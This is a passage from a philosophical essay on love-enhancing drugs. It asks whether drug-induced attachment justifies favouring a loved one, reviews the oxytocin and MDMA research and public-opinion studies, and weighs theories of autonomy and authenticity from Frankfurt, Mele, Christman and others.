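A better answer is that love multiplies reasons instead of adding to them. If love multiplies by 2.5, B's 10 units still become 25, but a card whose fate matters to nobody stays at zero. This may be too strict, since Smith's blades of grass suggest that the man has some reason to keep his card dry. Bagley, however, likens a man who sees nothing of value in the card to Warren Quinn's example of a man with a primitive urge to turn on every radio he sees, and an urge like that doesn't seem to give anyone a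 reason. B's life, unlike the card, is plainly worth saving. But so are the strangers' lives, and multiplication doesn't explain why a pill should make B's count for 2.5 times as much.

### Reasons to become attached

A reason to cause an attachment is different from the reasons a person has once attached. Chang similarly distinguishes the reasons for creating a reason from the reason created. A stepfather may take a bonding drug because the boy needs an affectionate parent. When the boy later falls ill, the illness is the stepfather's reason to sit up with him. If a rich eccentric offered A a million dollars to love B, A would have a reason to take the drug, but the money would not be a reason to save B ahead of anyone else.

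Someone can therefore have good reason to avoid an attachment that would give them reasons if they had it. Suppose again that love adds 15 units. A should not take the pill, because it would lead A to save 10 units' worth of life instead of 20. Once A has taken it, A should refuse an antidote, because it would lead A to choose the option worth 20 instead of the one worth 25. Each choice is right by the reasons A has at the time. If the extra reason has to come from a shared history, the totals remain 10 and 20. A should then take the antidote, and saving B would still be a mistake, though the pill would explain it.

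## What can love drugs do, and is the love they sustain worth having?

The pill in the riverbank case works at once, makes A love one particular person and has a lasting effect. No existing drug does all of this. Since 2008, philosophers have debated drugs that might do less, such as help a couple like Hanna and Tom stay in love. They mostly ask whether love that depends on a drug is worth having, which is easy to confuse with the separate question of whether such love justifies favoritism.

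In *Neuroenhancement of Love and Marriage*, Savulescu and Sandberg (2008) started the debate by arguing that couples should be free to strengthen their love with drugs and often have good reason to do so. Stable relationships tend to make people happier and healthier, yet many relationships fail. At British divorce rates of the time, about two in five marriages would end in divorce, and half of the marriages that ended in 2003 had lasted less than eleven years. Savulescu and Sandberg think evolution is partly responsible. They estimate that our distant ancestors had a life expectancy of around thirty, and that at least half of their marriages ended within fifteen years, usually because one partner died. Natural selection therefore had little chance to favor love that lasts fifty years.

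The estimate is shaky, because a life expectancy that low mostly reflects deaths in childhood, and people who survived long enough to marry often lived well past thirty. But the proposal doesn't depend on the estimate. If love often fades sooner than couples want, they have a reason to look for help, whatever the cause.

### Voles and nasal sprays

Savulescu and Sandberg adopted the anthropologist Helen Fisher's division of love into lust, attraction and attachment. Lust makes people seek sex with any suitable partner and depends on hormones such as testosterone. Attraction narrows their attention to one person and involves dopamine and adrenaline. Attachment keeps a couple together after the early excitement has passed, and Fisher links it to the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin. If each phase has its own chemistry, supplying the right chemical might strengthen it.

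Much of the early optimism came from experiments on voles. Prairie voles form lifelong pairs, while their close relatives, montane and meadow voles, do not. Infusing oxytocin into the brains of female prairie voles and vasopressin into the brains of males helped them form bonds even without mating. The same hormones had no such effect on montane voles, whose receptors for them are distributed differently. Meadow voles became monogamous after researchers transferred the gene for a vasopressin receptor from prairie voles into their brains. Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu report in *The Medicalization of Love* (2014) that voles that would normally have bonded failed to do so after receiving a drug that blocks oxytocin, and took an interest in new partners.

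People can take oxytocin as a nasal spray. *The Medicalization of Love* imagines a married couple, John and Lisa, working with a counselor on their communication. The counselor tells them about research in which oxytocin reduced stress and helped some couples talk more productively. After she explains the risks and screens them for health problems, they agree to take regular doses under her supervision.

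The case for oxytocin has since weakened. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated a famous experiment in which the spray had seemed to make people more willing to trust a stranger with money. They used a much larger sample and found no overall effect. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues reported that prairie voles still formed pair bonds after gene editing left them without working oxytocin receptors. Oxytocin may still prompt bonding in voles, but they evidently don't need it to bond. There is less reason than there was in 2008 to expect a spray to do much for a marriage.

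Even the studies that find an effect may not be about attachment. Herissone-Kelly (2022), in *The Evidence for the Pharmaceutical Strengthening of Attachment*, objects that Fisher treats attachment as a drive or a feeling. Hunger goes away when you eat and comes back later, but Hanna doesn't become less attached to Tom by spending an evening with him. She is also still attached to him when she is asleep and feels nothing. Herissone-Kelly concludes that attachment is a settled disposition. A drug that strengthened it would have to make this disposition last longer or survive more trouble.

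Supporters of love drugs cite an experiment in which an oxytocin spray led men in committed relationships, but not single men, to keep a greater distance from an attractive female experimenter. This suggests that oxytocin promotes fidelity. Herissone-Kelly replies that the men may only have felt a surge of affection for their partners, or felt more attached for the moment. Neither feeling shows that their attachment had become more resilient, and no experiment this short could show it. Supporters also point out that brain areas rich in oxytocin receptors are more active when people look at photographs of their partners than at photographs of acquaintances, but those areas may respond because the people are already attached.

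Herissone-Kelly accepts that the treated voles became attached, and he doesn't rule out a drug that could do the same for people. A study that followed couples for years after the last dose would be much better evidence. Until one exists, the drugs in this debate are closer to the pill that makes someone affectionate for an evening than to the one Ines took. A passing surge of affection wouldn't give Hanna an extra reason to save Tom even on Frankfurt's view, because he thinks such reasons come from lasting care.

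### From oxytocin to MDMA

Supporters of love drugs have turned to MDMA (ecstasy), which makes people less anxious and more open with one another. Savulescu and Sandberg mentioned it only briefly, but it is central to the 2020 book *Love Drugs* by Brian Earp and Savulescu. In the chapter *Ecstasy as Therapy*, Earp says that therapists widely used MDMA with couples into the 1980s, often to good effect, until it was banned for largely political reasons. He denies that it is just "emotional glue" that keeps people together however badly suited they are, because with a therapist's guidance some couples may realize that they should separate, and may do so more kindly.

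Savulescu and his colleagues have become more cautious as the drugs they discuss have changed. Herissone-Kelly's *Controlling Love* points out that they used to say some couples would have good reason to take love drugs. They now say only that there is good reason to do more research on MDMA and psychedelics. *Natural Selection, Childrearing, and the Ethics of Marriage (and Divorce)* (Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu, 2012) even suggested that some couples with children might be obliged to take love drugs, but Earp and Savulescu had dropped that idea by 2020.

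The evidence on MDMA for couples is still limited. In Freethink's interview *The case for love-enhancing drugs*, Earp describes a pilot study in which one partner had post-traumatic stress disorder and both took MDMA during therapy. The pilot that Candice Monson and colleagues published in 2020 had six couples and no control group, so it can't show how much of any improvement came from the drug. In August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration declined to approve MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for another large trial. Although that decision concerned treating patients, a treatment meant to improve marriages would face the same demand for evidence.

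### Producing attachment and making room for it

Suppose a drug does help Hanna, whose love for Tom has begun to fade. Herissone-Kelly distinguishes two ways it could work. On what he calls the productive account, the drug strengthens her attachment directly, provided other conditions are right. On the facilitative account, it produces something else, such as calm or empathy, which makes it easier for attachment to grow but doesn't guarantee it. For example, Hanna might become less irritable, listen to Tom properly for the first time in months, and remember why she likes him.

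*The Medicalization of Love* allows for both possibilities, saying that a drug might act on the biological basis of attachment or promote "more empathic states of mind". MDMA-assisted therapy looks mostly facilitative, since the couple spend the session talking and the drug makes that easier. An antidepressant can be even more indirect. If Hanna's husband is too depressed to take an interest in her, and a pill lifts the depression, Herissone-Kelly would say that the pill has only removed an obstacle and hasn't manipulated his love.

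The distinction matters for favoritism because a couple on a facilitative drug still does much of what normally justifies partiality. They talk, make up after quarrels and look after each other, and this becomes part of their shared history. A productive drug would add nothing to that history. On Kolodny's view, this would hardly matter for Hanna, who already has ten years with Tom, but would matter a great deal for Ines, who has almost no history with Paul.

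Herissone-Kelly thinks we needn't decide which account is correct, because on either one we have reason to doubt that the resulting attachment would be desirable.

### Wanting to be the source of someone's love

Nyholm (2015) gives the best-known argument for that doubt in *Love Troubles*. He objects that Savulescu and his colleagues mostly treat love as a means to health and happiness, whereas most of us also want it for its own sake. So he asks what we want when we want love in this way, and whether a drug could supply it.

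Nyholm imagines two discoveries. In the first, you believe your partner loves you without any help, then learn that they have needed a drug to stay attached to you. In the second, you believe your partner needs the drug, then learn that they have never taken it. He expects that many people would be disappointed by the first discovery and pleased by the second.

To explain these reactions, he adapts three conditions from the philosopher Philip Pettit:

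- The lover's care is robust, so it survives changes such as a new job or a new haircut.
- The care comes from something inside the lover, such as a disposition or an attitude.
- The beloved brings out that inner disposition by being who they are.

A drug might help with the first condition by making the attachment more durable. But if the lover needs the drug to have the right inner disposition, then the drug, rather than the beloved, brings it out. Nyholm thinks that part of what a lover gives us is confirmation that we are lovable, meaning that we can inspire devotion. We want to be the source of the other person's love, and the drug would take that away.

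Hichem Naar replied that this asks too much of the beloved. Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu set out his reply and agree with it in *The Medicalization of Love: Response to Critics*. Nothing has a single cause, so Tom can explain at most part of Hanna's love. Nyholm could say that Tom need only be the most important immediate cause, but Naar thinks that even this underrates good health, background music, dancing and romantic weekends. Many relationships would never have begun without such things, and nobody concludes that the partners aren't really the source of each other's love.

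But Naar wouldn't want a drug that directly made his partner joyful whenever she saw him and sad whenever he left, especially if she had to keep taking it. He is more open to one that put her in the mood to spend time with him and listen to his stories. His reply therefore works best for drugs of this second, facilitative kind.

Michael Hauskeller thinks this sort of reply leads to a dilemma. If love drugs are powerful, they give us and others a frightening degree of control over whom we love. If they have only a slight effect, we might as well stick to wine, chocolate and counseling. Earp and colleagues answer that there is plenty of room between chocolate and mind control, and that MDMA-assisted therapy would fall there. They also point out that doctors already prescribe drugs that can affect relationships, including antidepressants and the contraceptive pill. This answers the dilemma as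 Hauskeller states it, but leaves open how strong the effect can be before the beloved stops being the main source of the love.

### Loving, and loving Gill

Spreeuwenberg (2019), in *Taking the love pill*, argues that Nyholm and Naar are talking about different drugs. One sort would make a person more capable of love in general and leave other factors to determine whom they love. The other would make them love a particular person. Spreeuwenberg thinks Naar is right that the first sort leaves the beloved as the source of the love, and that Nyholm is right that the second sort would not.

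She applies this to one of Savulescu and Sandberg's examples. Jack and Gill are not in love, but they live together because they have a child from an accidental pregnancy. Jack's depression prevents him from falling in love with Gill. Savulescu and Sandberg argue that taking Prozac would be as acceptable for him as for a depressed man who used to love his wife. They conclude that people may be mistaken to worry more about starting love with drugs than about maintaining it. Spreeuwenberg replies that it depends on whether Jack needs help to love anyone at all or to love Gill in particular. If he can't love anyone while he is depressed, Prozac only restores an ability, and Gill herself can then inspire his love. If he falls in love easily with other women and needs a drug only for Gill, she has much more reason to mind.

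Spreeuwenberg tentatively suggests that this has to do with freedom. We want a lover to be able to reflect on us and choose to commit, and a drug that determined whom someone loves would make that person more like a programmed robot. She admits it is unclear when a drug stops helping love and starts determining it.

One of Savulescu and Sandberg's suggestions shows how hard it is to draw this line. They propose giving people bonding drugs while they are in close contact with their partners, so that the drug reinforces that bond. Such a drug would attach Jack to whoever was in the room, and somebody would have arranged for that person to be Gill. So we can't classify a drug by its chemistry alone. We also have to ask how the other person came to be there. When Hanna takes the drug with Tom, he is there because of the life they have had together, whereas a dinner guest who drugs A is there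 because he planned it.

### Gordon's football match and Cupid's arrow

Emma Gordon raises a more basic objection in her 2023 book *Human Enhancement and Well-Being*. Nyholm (2024) quotes the objection at length in *More love troubles* before replying. Gordon says that Nyholm confuses what causes a love with the way someone loves. Loving Tom for his own sake is a way of loving him, whereas a drug that starts or sustains the love is a cause of it. A person can love someone for their own sake, or for their money, with or without a drug.

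Nyholm also requires that the lover love the beloved in virtue of who they are. Gordon uses a football match to show that a drug needn't prevent this. Partick Thistle, a Scottish club, beat Motherwell in virtue of scoring one more goal, since that is what winning consists in. The players also trained hard and had a good breakfast, and they might not have scored otherwise. The breakfast helps to explain how the goals came about, so it doesn't compete with them as an explanation of the victory. Gordon thinks that Hanna can similarly love Tom in virtue of who he is, even if a drug helped to make this possible. Gordon concedes that the love might fall short if it were primarily due to the drug.

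Nyholm accepts the distinction between causes and ways of loving, but thinks causes still matter. He imagines Cupid shooting A with a magic arrow as A walks near B. A immediately values B for B's own sake, and says so sincerely. Nyholm thinks that B, who wants A's love, would much prefer it to have developed through getting to know each other, spending time together and building a shared history. B would find this more flattering, and would be more certain that A's love was real. If so, people want to be the cause of others' love for them as well as to be loved in the right way.

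Nyholm also doubts that love is enough like football for the comparison to work. Football has a rule that the team with more goals wins, but no rules define what it is to love someone. When we say that Hanna loves Tom in virtue of who he is, Nyholm thinks we partly mean that who he is *caused* her to love him. He adds that football has rules against doping, so a team can sometimes lose its victory because of a drug. And he now doubts that drugs would make love more robust. If Hanna would stop loving Tom as soon as she ran out of pills, her love is brittle in at least one important respect.

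The Cupid case supports Nyholm less than it seems to, because its two versions differ in two ways. The version B prefers has no arrow, but it also has a shared history that the other lacks, and B might simply want the history. A fairer test would give A and B ten years together in both versions and let the arrow sustain A's love in only one. The two pieces of news come closer to this test, because the couple's past is the same in both. But Tom might be disappointed to hear about Hanna's pills because they show that her love had been failing. He might be just as disappointed to hear that she had spent a year talking to a therapist about whether to leave him.

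Nyholm and Gordon disagree less than their arguments suggest. Gordon mostly has in mind existing couples who need a boost, and Nyholm grants that such couples' love might be almost as valuable as love without drugs. Both think that love is less desirable the more it depends on the drug. Savulescu and Sandberg had already conceded that love which starts with a drug is more likely to be inauthentic, because its cause may be the drug and not the person loved. They added that it could become authentic over the couple's life together, as can happen in arranged marriages.

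Even if Nyholm is right that Hanna's love would be worth less to Tom if it depended on a pill, she doesn't necessarily have less reason to save him. Tom might be disappointed to learn about the pills, but he would hardly think she should have left him in the river. Nyholm's argument is about what Tom wants to receive, not about Hanna's reasons for helping him. It bears on her reasons only if love gives reasons because it is valuable, as Smith believes. A less valuable love might then give a weaker reason.

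### Can users know that it is love?

In *Controlling Love*, Herissone-Kelly considers an established couple who, in the best possible circumstances, take drugs that copy the chemicals our bodies produce when we are in love. He thinks there are three possible outcomes. In two, the resulting state is neither authentic love nor a basis on which it could develop. In the third, it may be one or the other. The couple can't tell which outcome they have, so even if their love is authentic, they will always have reason to doubt it.

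Herissone-Kelly thinks taking the drugs would probably be undesirable, but he doesn't infer that it would be wrong. He thinks it might be wrong to sell them by promising results that buyers could never confirm.

Couples who have never taken a drug can't be certain about their love either. Hanna might have stayed with Tom out of habit or fear of being alone. The drug gives her a specific reason for doubt, which is worse than the general possibility of being wrong, but she could test it by stopping the drug for a year. If she still loved Tom, that would be good evidence that her love didn't depend on the drug. If she no longer loved him, she still wouldn't know whether it had been love, because ordinary love can fade too.

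This uncertainty would matter most if Hanna needed authentic love to have a reason to put Tom first, because she would then stand on the riverbank not knowing whether she had that reason. But she does know that she has spent ten years with him.

### When love helps to choose the drug

So far Hanna has taken the drug because she wanted to. Earp and Savulescu insist on this, and say that it should be a crime to give anyone a love drug without their informed consent. Lopez-Cantero (2020), in *Love by (Someone Else's) Choice*, examines their conditions for prescribing drugs that end love, for instance love for an abuser, and argues that they also apply to drugs that sustain it. Adapted in this way, the conditions are:

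- The person's present lack of feeling is undesirable, and they themselves see it that way.
- They choose the drug voluntarily and with informed consent, and reasonably believe that it will help them achieve a rational goal.
- They can't get the feelings back without the drug, or could do so only at a cost they reasonably find unacceptable.

Earp and Savulescu's main example is a couple, Stella and Mario, who have gradually become little more than co-parents and want to be in love again. Lopez-Cantero explains that this is a higher-order desire, a desire about what to desire. Stella doesn't currently want Mario, but she wants to want him. Earp and Savulescu think her higher-order desires best express her own idea of a good life. They therefore think a drug that brings her feelings into line with these desires makes her more autonomous, provided nobody has pressured her.

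Lopez-Cantero objects that love itself can change what people want to want. Suppose Mario is keen to try the drug and Stella is not. She still cares about him, so she thinks about what he wants, and after a few weeks she wants it too. He hasn't threatened or deceived her, but her choice isn't free from outside influence, because his preference is the main reason she changed her mind. Lopez-Cantero cites Andrew McGee's view that people who love each other must shape each other's choices. If that is right, a test that ruled out such influence would rule out many ordinary decisions couples make together.

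She thinks that choosing a love drug because one's partner wants it could increase a person's autonomy in some cases and damage it in others. Supporters therefore need a better account of autonomy and informed consent before the drugs reach the public. Her example of love enhancement is the couple in the film *Phantom Thread*. The woman cooks her husband poisonous mushrooms so that he will be helpless and need her, and he eats them knowingly.

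Her point becomes more troubling if a couple have to keep taking the drug. Stella agrees to the first dose based on whatever she still feels for Mario, but she may sincerely agree to the tenth partly because the first nine made her love him more. A doctor could partly address this problem by asking her again after a break from the drug.

### What most people think

Savulescu and his colleagues often compare love drugs to things couples already do, such as taking a romantic holiday. In *Prescription for Love* (2023; journal version 2024), Lantian, Boudesseul and Cova tested whether the public sees love drugs that way. In their first study, 186 students in France and Peru read about a thirty-year-old who loves their partner of ten years less than before. A doctor prescribes either a pill or psychological therapy, and the treatment works. The students rated how morally justified the decision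 was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 2.72 for the pill and 3.62 for therapy.

The scores may be low partly because the story left it unclear whether the partner had agreed beforehand. In the second study, with 693 participants in the United States, the partner in the story consented. The researchers also added a version in which the person simply decides to do things like spending more time with their partner. The averages, again out of 7, were as follows.

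| Question | Pill | Therapy | More time together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the decision morally justified? | 4.38 | 4.93 | 5.85 |
| Is the resulting love authentic? | 3.62 | 4.32 | 5.39 |
| Will the love last? | 3.81 | 4.31 | 4.85 |
| Would you have done the same? | 3.50 | 4.26 | 5.50 |
| Is the story realistic? | 3.28 | 3.70 | 5.48 |

The participants disapproved of the pill more than of therapy, partly because they thought the resulting love was less authentic. This remained true when Lantian and colleagues controlled for how intense and lasting people expected the love to be, so people seem to care about authenticity itself and not only about those qualities. But the researchers varied the treatment, not the participants' views about authenticity, so some people may have disapproved of the pill first and therefore called the love inauthentic.

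Only a minority of participants would ban the treatment they read about, about 39 percent for the pill and 27 percent for therapy. Ratings of authenticity differed more between therapy and time together than between therapy and the pill. Lantian and colleagues infer that people don't object only to chemicals, and may be suspicious of any unusual method of engineering one's own feelings. They may be right, but the first study's story described the therapy as "revolutionary" and "100% reliable", unlike any therapy most people have come across. If participants in the second study were reacting to something equally odd, the low realism scores for both treatments might explain part of the gap between therapy and time together.

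Buyukbabani, Earp and colleagues (2024) make a related objection, that the pill has little in common with the drugs Earp and Savulescu discuss. Moral acceptance was much higher when they gave people more realistic stories, such as ones about MDMA-assisted couples therapy. Earp has defended love drugs for years, so independent replication would be useful, but the result is what one would expect if people mind love potions more than help with talking to each other.

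These findings count against the claim that everybody already accepts love drugs in principle because everybody accepts romantic holidays. They don't show that people are right to see a difference, since a majority can be mistaken about what makes love authentic. We also learn very little from them about favoritism. The participants judged whether someone was justified in taking a pill and whether the resulting love was real, but nobody asked them whether that person could now put their partner ahead of a stranger. Someone who gave the love 2 out of 7 for authenticity might still think that a man should rescue his wife of ten years first. To find out, researchers would have to describe two marriages of the same length, with the drug used in only one, and ask whether each husband should rescue his wife before a stranger.

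## Does an attachment's history decide whether it is one's own?

So far it has not mattered who gave Ines the drug. Suppose it was Paul, who put it in her tea the day after the wedding without asking. She has since found out, and she is still glad to love him. Some philosophers think her gladness is enough to make the love her own, while others think what Paul did prevents it from being hers, however she feels now.

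On the structural view, an attitude is a person's own if it fits their present reflective attitudes, whatever its origin. A historical condition requires that the attitude also came about in an acceptable way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* illustrates the difference with weight and sunburn. You can find out what a thing weighs without knowing its past, but a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. The question is whether we can tell that Ines's love is her own without knowing how it arose.

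### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Frankfurt bases his structural view on the difference between first-order desires, which are for things or activities, and higher-order desires, such as Stella's desire to want Mario. *Wholehearted Love* (Jech 2009) gives the example of Saint Augustine, who wanted honors, money and sex, and was disgusted with himself for wanting them. Frankfurt says that a person identifies with a desire when they side with it and want it to move them to act, and he counts such a desire as truly theirs.

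When Frankfurt's unwilling addict gives in to his craving, he is overcome by a desire he wishes he didn't have. The willing addict can't resist his craving either, but he is glad to have it, and giving in to it is his own act. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is. Ines resembles the willing addict, while a divorced man who still loves his ex-wife and wishes he didn't resembles the unwilling one.

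Critics ask why a higher-order desire should have this authority, since it too may have merely happened to the person. Frankfurt answered at one stage that the desire has authority if no other higher-order desire opposes it and the person judges that further thought would not change their mind. But an addict who has stopped struggling because he thinks nothing can help him may meet both conditions. Frankfurt therefore came to require that the person actively and wholeheartedly endorse the desire. If Ines had merely resigned herself to loving Paul, her love would fail this test.

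On Frankfurt's view, it makes no difference that Paul drugged Ines. In a 2002 reply to a critic, he wrote that if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, that person would be responsible for the choices it led to, because circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes the same reply as also requiring that a person's desires be fairly well integrated with the rest of their psychology. Ines might not meet this requirement on the first morning, when none of her plans or habits involve Paul, but she could after a few months of marriage. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, makes this kind of integration the whole test: a person owns a mental state if and only if it belongs to, or is partly grounded by, a coherent set of their psychological states.

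### Ann, Beth and the dean

The philosopher Alfred Mele published the best-known counterexample in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. After years of thinking about how she wants to live, Beth has decided that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth is now Ann's psychological twin in this respect, and if she reflects on her new life, she fully endorses it.

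Ann and Beth have the same present attitudes, so Frankfurt has to judge them alike. But most people want to say that Ann's devotion to her work is her own and Beth's is not.

Mele explains the difference by saying that Beth is "compelled", in a special sense, to have her new values, and that nobody autonomously possesses an attitude they are compelled to have. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, sets out the definition. A person is compelled to have an attitude if all of these are true:

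- They came to have it in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise their values rationally.
- As a result of the bypassing, they are practically unable to shed it. Nothing they could voluntarily do would put them in a position to shed it, and nothing else is going to.
- They did not arrange or carry out the bypassing themselves.
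- They neither have nor used to have attitudes that would support their identifying with it. (Attitudes that are themselves unsheddable results of bypassing they didn't ask for do not count.)

If Ines had taken the drug on purpose, she would have arranged the bypassing herself, so she would not be compelled to love Paul. The same is true of the stepfather who takes a bonding drug and of a couple who ask their doctor for one. Even though Paul drugged her, Ines may not be compelled if she had been hoping to fall in love with her new husband, because that hope supports identifying with the love. Paul still wronged her, but that doesn't determine whether the love is hers.

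Mele's definition is harder to apply to love than to a work ethic, because deep love is usually hard to shed however it began. Frankfurt even regards this as a mark of love. Weimer, using one of Mele's examples, allows that a devoted father's values can be his own even though he can't uproot them. Whether the definition counts love as one's own therefore depends almost entirely on whether its history bypassed the person's capacities for control. Hanna had many chances to reconsider during her ten years with Tom. A woman who falls helplessly in love across a crowded room has no chance to reconsider first, and it isn't obvious that her capacities for control play any more part than Ines's did.

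Weimer agrees that history matters but thinks a person also needs continuing control. In an example he takes from Mele, an addiction researcher named Alice deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin. She later learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought, and finds that she can't get rid of the craving. She developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. Weimer adds that a person must be able to recognize serious evidence that they should give up an attitude, and to act on that judgment. Suppose the CIA will destroy the lives of a man's children unless he uproots his parental values. Weimer doubts that the man still controls those values if he can't see that they now give him reason to give them up. By this standard, even a love drug that Ines chose freely could leave her with a love that isn't her own, if it made her unable to take in evidence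 that Paul was dangerous.

Mele's current condition is narrower and concerns responsibility. A person is not responsible for an act if three things are true. First, for years the person had values that ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and was responsible for having those values. Second, manipulators suddenly and radically changed those values so that the act became attractive, and the person neither consented to the change nor was responsible for it. Third, the person now cannot bring themselves to do otherwise, or can do so only through implanted values radically unlike the ones they lost. Mele's standard example is an exceptionally kind woman who wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. Ines's case is much less extreme. Her earlier values never ruled out wanting to save Paul from drowning, so this condition gives no reason to deny that she is responsible for saving him.

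Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends Frankfurt's conclusion even in extreme cases. He considers another woman Mele calls Beth, whom manipulators turn into a psychological double of the murderer Charles Manson. If she maliciously injures you, Talbert argues, she shows you real ill will, which is what we blame people for. Blame depends on her having treated her desire to hurt you as a good enough reason to do it, and you can know this without knowing where the desire came from. By the same reasoning, Ines shows Paul real good will when she pulls him from the river. This seems right but incomplete. We can resent what this Beth does and still think that the manipulators took something from her that nobody took from Manson.

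### Asking the person

John Christman thinks an attitude's history matters, but he lets the person concerned judge it. In 1991 his test was whether they approved, or would have approved, of how the attitude developed. By 2007 it was whether they would feel alienated from the attitude if they reflected critically and at length on how it arose. If they wouldn't, the attitude is theirs, provided they meet his other conditions. Ines knows about the tea and does not feel alienated from her love, so she seems to pass.

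Weimer objects that a person's answer depends on their present attitudes, which may be what the manipulators changed. Beth now values philosophy above almost everything, so she might well thank the dean. Christman can insist that nothing distort her reflection, but Beth reflects with the same values as Ann. To say that those values distort only Beth's reflection, he would have to point to where she got them, and then he would be judging the case directly by its history. The problem is especially serious for love drugs, because people readily forgive those they love. Ines's verdict on what Paul did would be more convincing if the drug had made her love somebody else.

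### Children and instant adults

A newborn has no values that anyone could bypass and no standpoint from which to approve of anything. If a child's first values therefore belonged to somebody else, it would be hard to see how anyone could ever have values of their own.

Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers deal with this by using different standards for children and adults. An adult's new values are authentic if the adult acquired them under the guidance of values they already had. A child's first values can be authentic only in relation to the responsible adult the child will become. It is acceptable to instill them as long as this doesn't prevent that adult from being responsible for what they later do because of them. So when parents encourage a girl to love her baby brother, her love can be her own even though she never had a chance to consider it first. (When such encouragement becomes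 indoctrination is a further question.)

Michael McKenna thinks luck determines which values small children start with, so how they got those values has no bearing on their first responsible acts. Mele disagrees. He imagines a kind little boy called Mickey, who is just becoming responsible for what he does. Manipulators give him a little rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him, partly because Mickey had already played a modest part in shaping his old values by learning from what he did. Similarly, if a four-year-old goes to bed attached to her grandmother and wakes up attached to a stranger, one could say the old attachment was more her own than the new one, even though she was too young to have chosen it.

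Athena, another of Mele's characters, comes into existence by magic as an adult, with a full set of beliefs, desires and values. Suppose she also loves a man called Leo, whom she has never met. Her attachment is built in, and nobody overrode anything in her to produce it.

For Frankfurt, the love is Athena's own if she is wholehearted about it. Matheson would ask whether it coheres with the rest of her psychology. On Christman's test, she must not feel alienated from it when she reflects on her strange beginning. Haji holds that a person can be responsible without a past, but that anyone who has a past must have the right sort, so Athena's lack of one doesn't rule out responsibility. Mele argued in 1995 that she could possess her attitudes autonomously, and he stipulated that she could shed any of them. But even if she could never stop loving Leo, she would not be compelled in his sense,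 because she had no earlier capacities that could have been bypassed.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza are more demanding. They think people must make the processes behind their actions their own by taking responsibility for them. Taking responsibility requires people to see themselves as having choices that affect the world and as fair targets for reactions such as gratitude and resentment, and to base these beliefs appropriately on evidence. If the evidence has to come from one's own past actions, Athena can't be responsible for the first thing she does for Leo. Mele replies that if she already sees herself in the right way, we need an argument for why it matters how she came to do so. Donald Davidson held that an exact copy of him that appeared by accident would have no thoughts at all. On such a view, Athena couldn't even love anyone.

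Mele is less confident about "minutelings". These are cloned bodies that scientists keep unconscious for years and then give a copy of a real person's psychology, including false memories. Each then lives for at most a minute, and Mele takes no stand on whether it is responsible for what it decides in that time.

His definition of compulsion therefore implies, oddly, that drugging an adult into devotion may leave her with a love that isn't her own, while creating an adult who is already devoted does not. That may be correct, since only the drugged woman had an earlier outlook to override. But then anyone who objects to making devoted beings, such as servants designed to love their work, can't do so on the grounds that the beings' love isn't their own.

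### Does love have to be free?

Derk Pereboom thinks nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve praise or blame, partly because he sees no relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. He denies that this threatens love. Parents rarely love their children because the children are free or deserve it, and a good character is lovable whether or not it merits praise. Love mainly involves wishing someone well, sharing many of their aims and wanting to be with them, and he thinks people can do all of this without free will.

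Haji and Cuypers (2007), in *Love Imperiled*, reply by focusing on loving acts. In their example, a mother gives her sick child a kidney purely out of love, without a thought about duty. She doesn't deserve moral praise, they think, but she is "commendable", or praiseworthy from the standpoint of love. Commendability is what we value most in loving behavior, and it requires as much freedom as moral praise does. If the lover isn't commendable, an act that meets love's demands is only an imitation of a loving act. They also think we value the emotional vulnerability that Kolodny describes, but ask why anyone would value it if somebody had engineered it.

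Much of what Pereboom says is about whether the person we love must be free, but a love drug raises the question of whether the lover must be. Only his account of what love involves answers that question, and Haji and Cuypers are right that it leaves out credit. But their examples don't show that credit requires love to have originated freely. They say that Williams's drowning wife would be put off if her husband said that love had required him to save her, and that we would value a trip to the ballet with a friend much less if the friend went grudgingly. These examples show that a loving act has to come from love. Ines's rescue of Paul does, and she isn't thinking about what love requires of her. As for engineered vulnerability, a boy whose stepfather lies awake worrying about him might value that very much, even if a drug had made the worry possible.

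Cushing's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on love describes a more direct argument by Haji. For one day, manipulators give a man called Romello all the psychological states that make up Romeo's love for Juliet. Haji thinks that anyone who would excuse a manipulated killer should deny that Romello loves Juliet, and that everyone should at least agree that his love is forced and worth less. The example is weaker than it looks, because love that vanishes overnight is a doubtful case of love whatever caused it. If the manipulators had left it in place for thirty years, and Romello had nursed Juliet through two illnesses, far fewer people would call it fake.

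Haji's example about apology is better. Seth harms you and expresses sorrow, but you then discover that manipulators produced the sorrow. You wouldn't accept it as genuine. One plausible explanation is that sorrow ought to come from seeing what one has done, and Seth's didn't. Perhaps engineered love troubles us for a similar reason, which is that the lover may never have responded to the beloved at all. That would be a problem on an appraisal view such as Velleman's or Lord's, but it is not a lack of free will.

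### Could God cause people to love him?

Philosophers of religion have a version of this dispute. Some say God permits evil because creatures need free will to love him. Peter van Inwagen argues that loving someone means freely choosing to be united with them, so even an all-powerful God had to risk rejection. Ron sets out two replies in *Love Potions and Love Letters*. Kenneth Himma observes that young children and pets can love although they lack a developed capacity for free choice. Laura Ekstrom notes that good parents don't choose to love their children. She adds that if we discovered that earlier causes determine everything we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never loved anyone.

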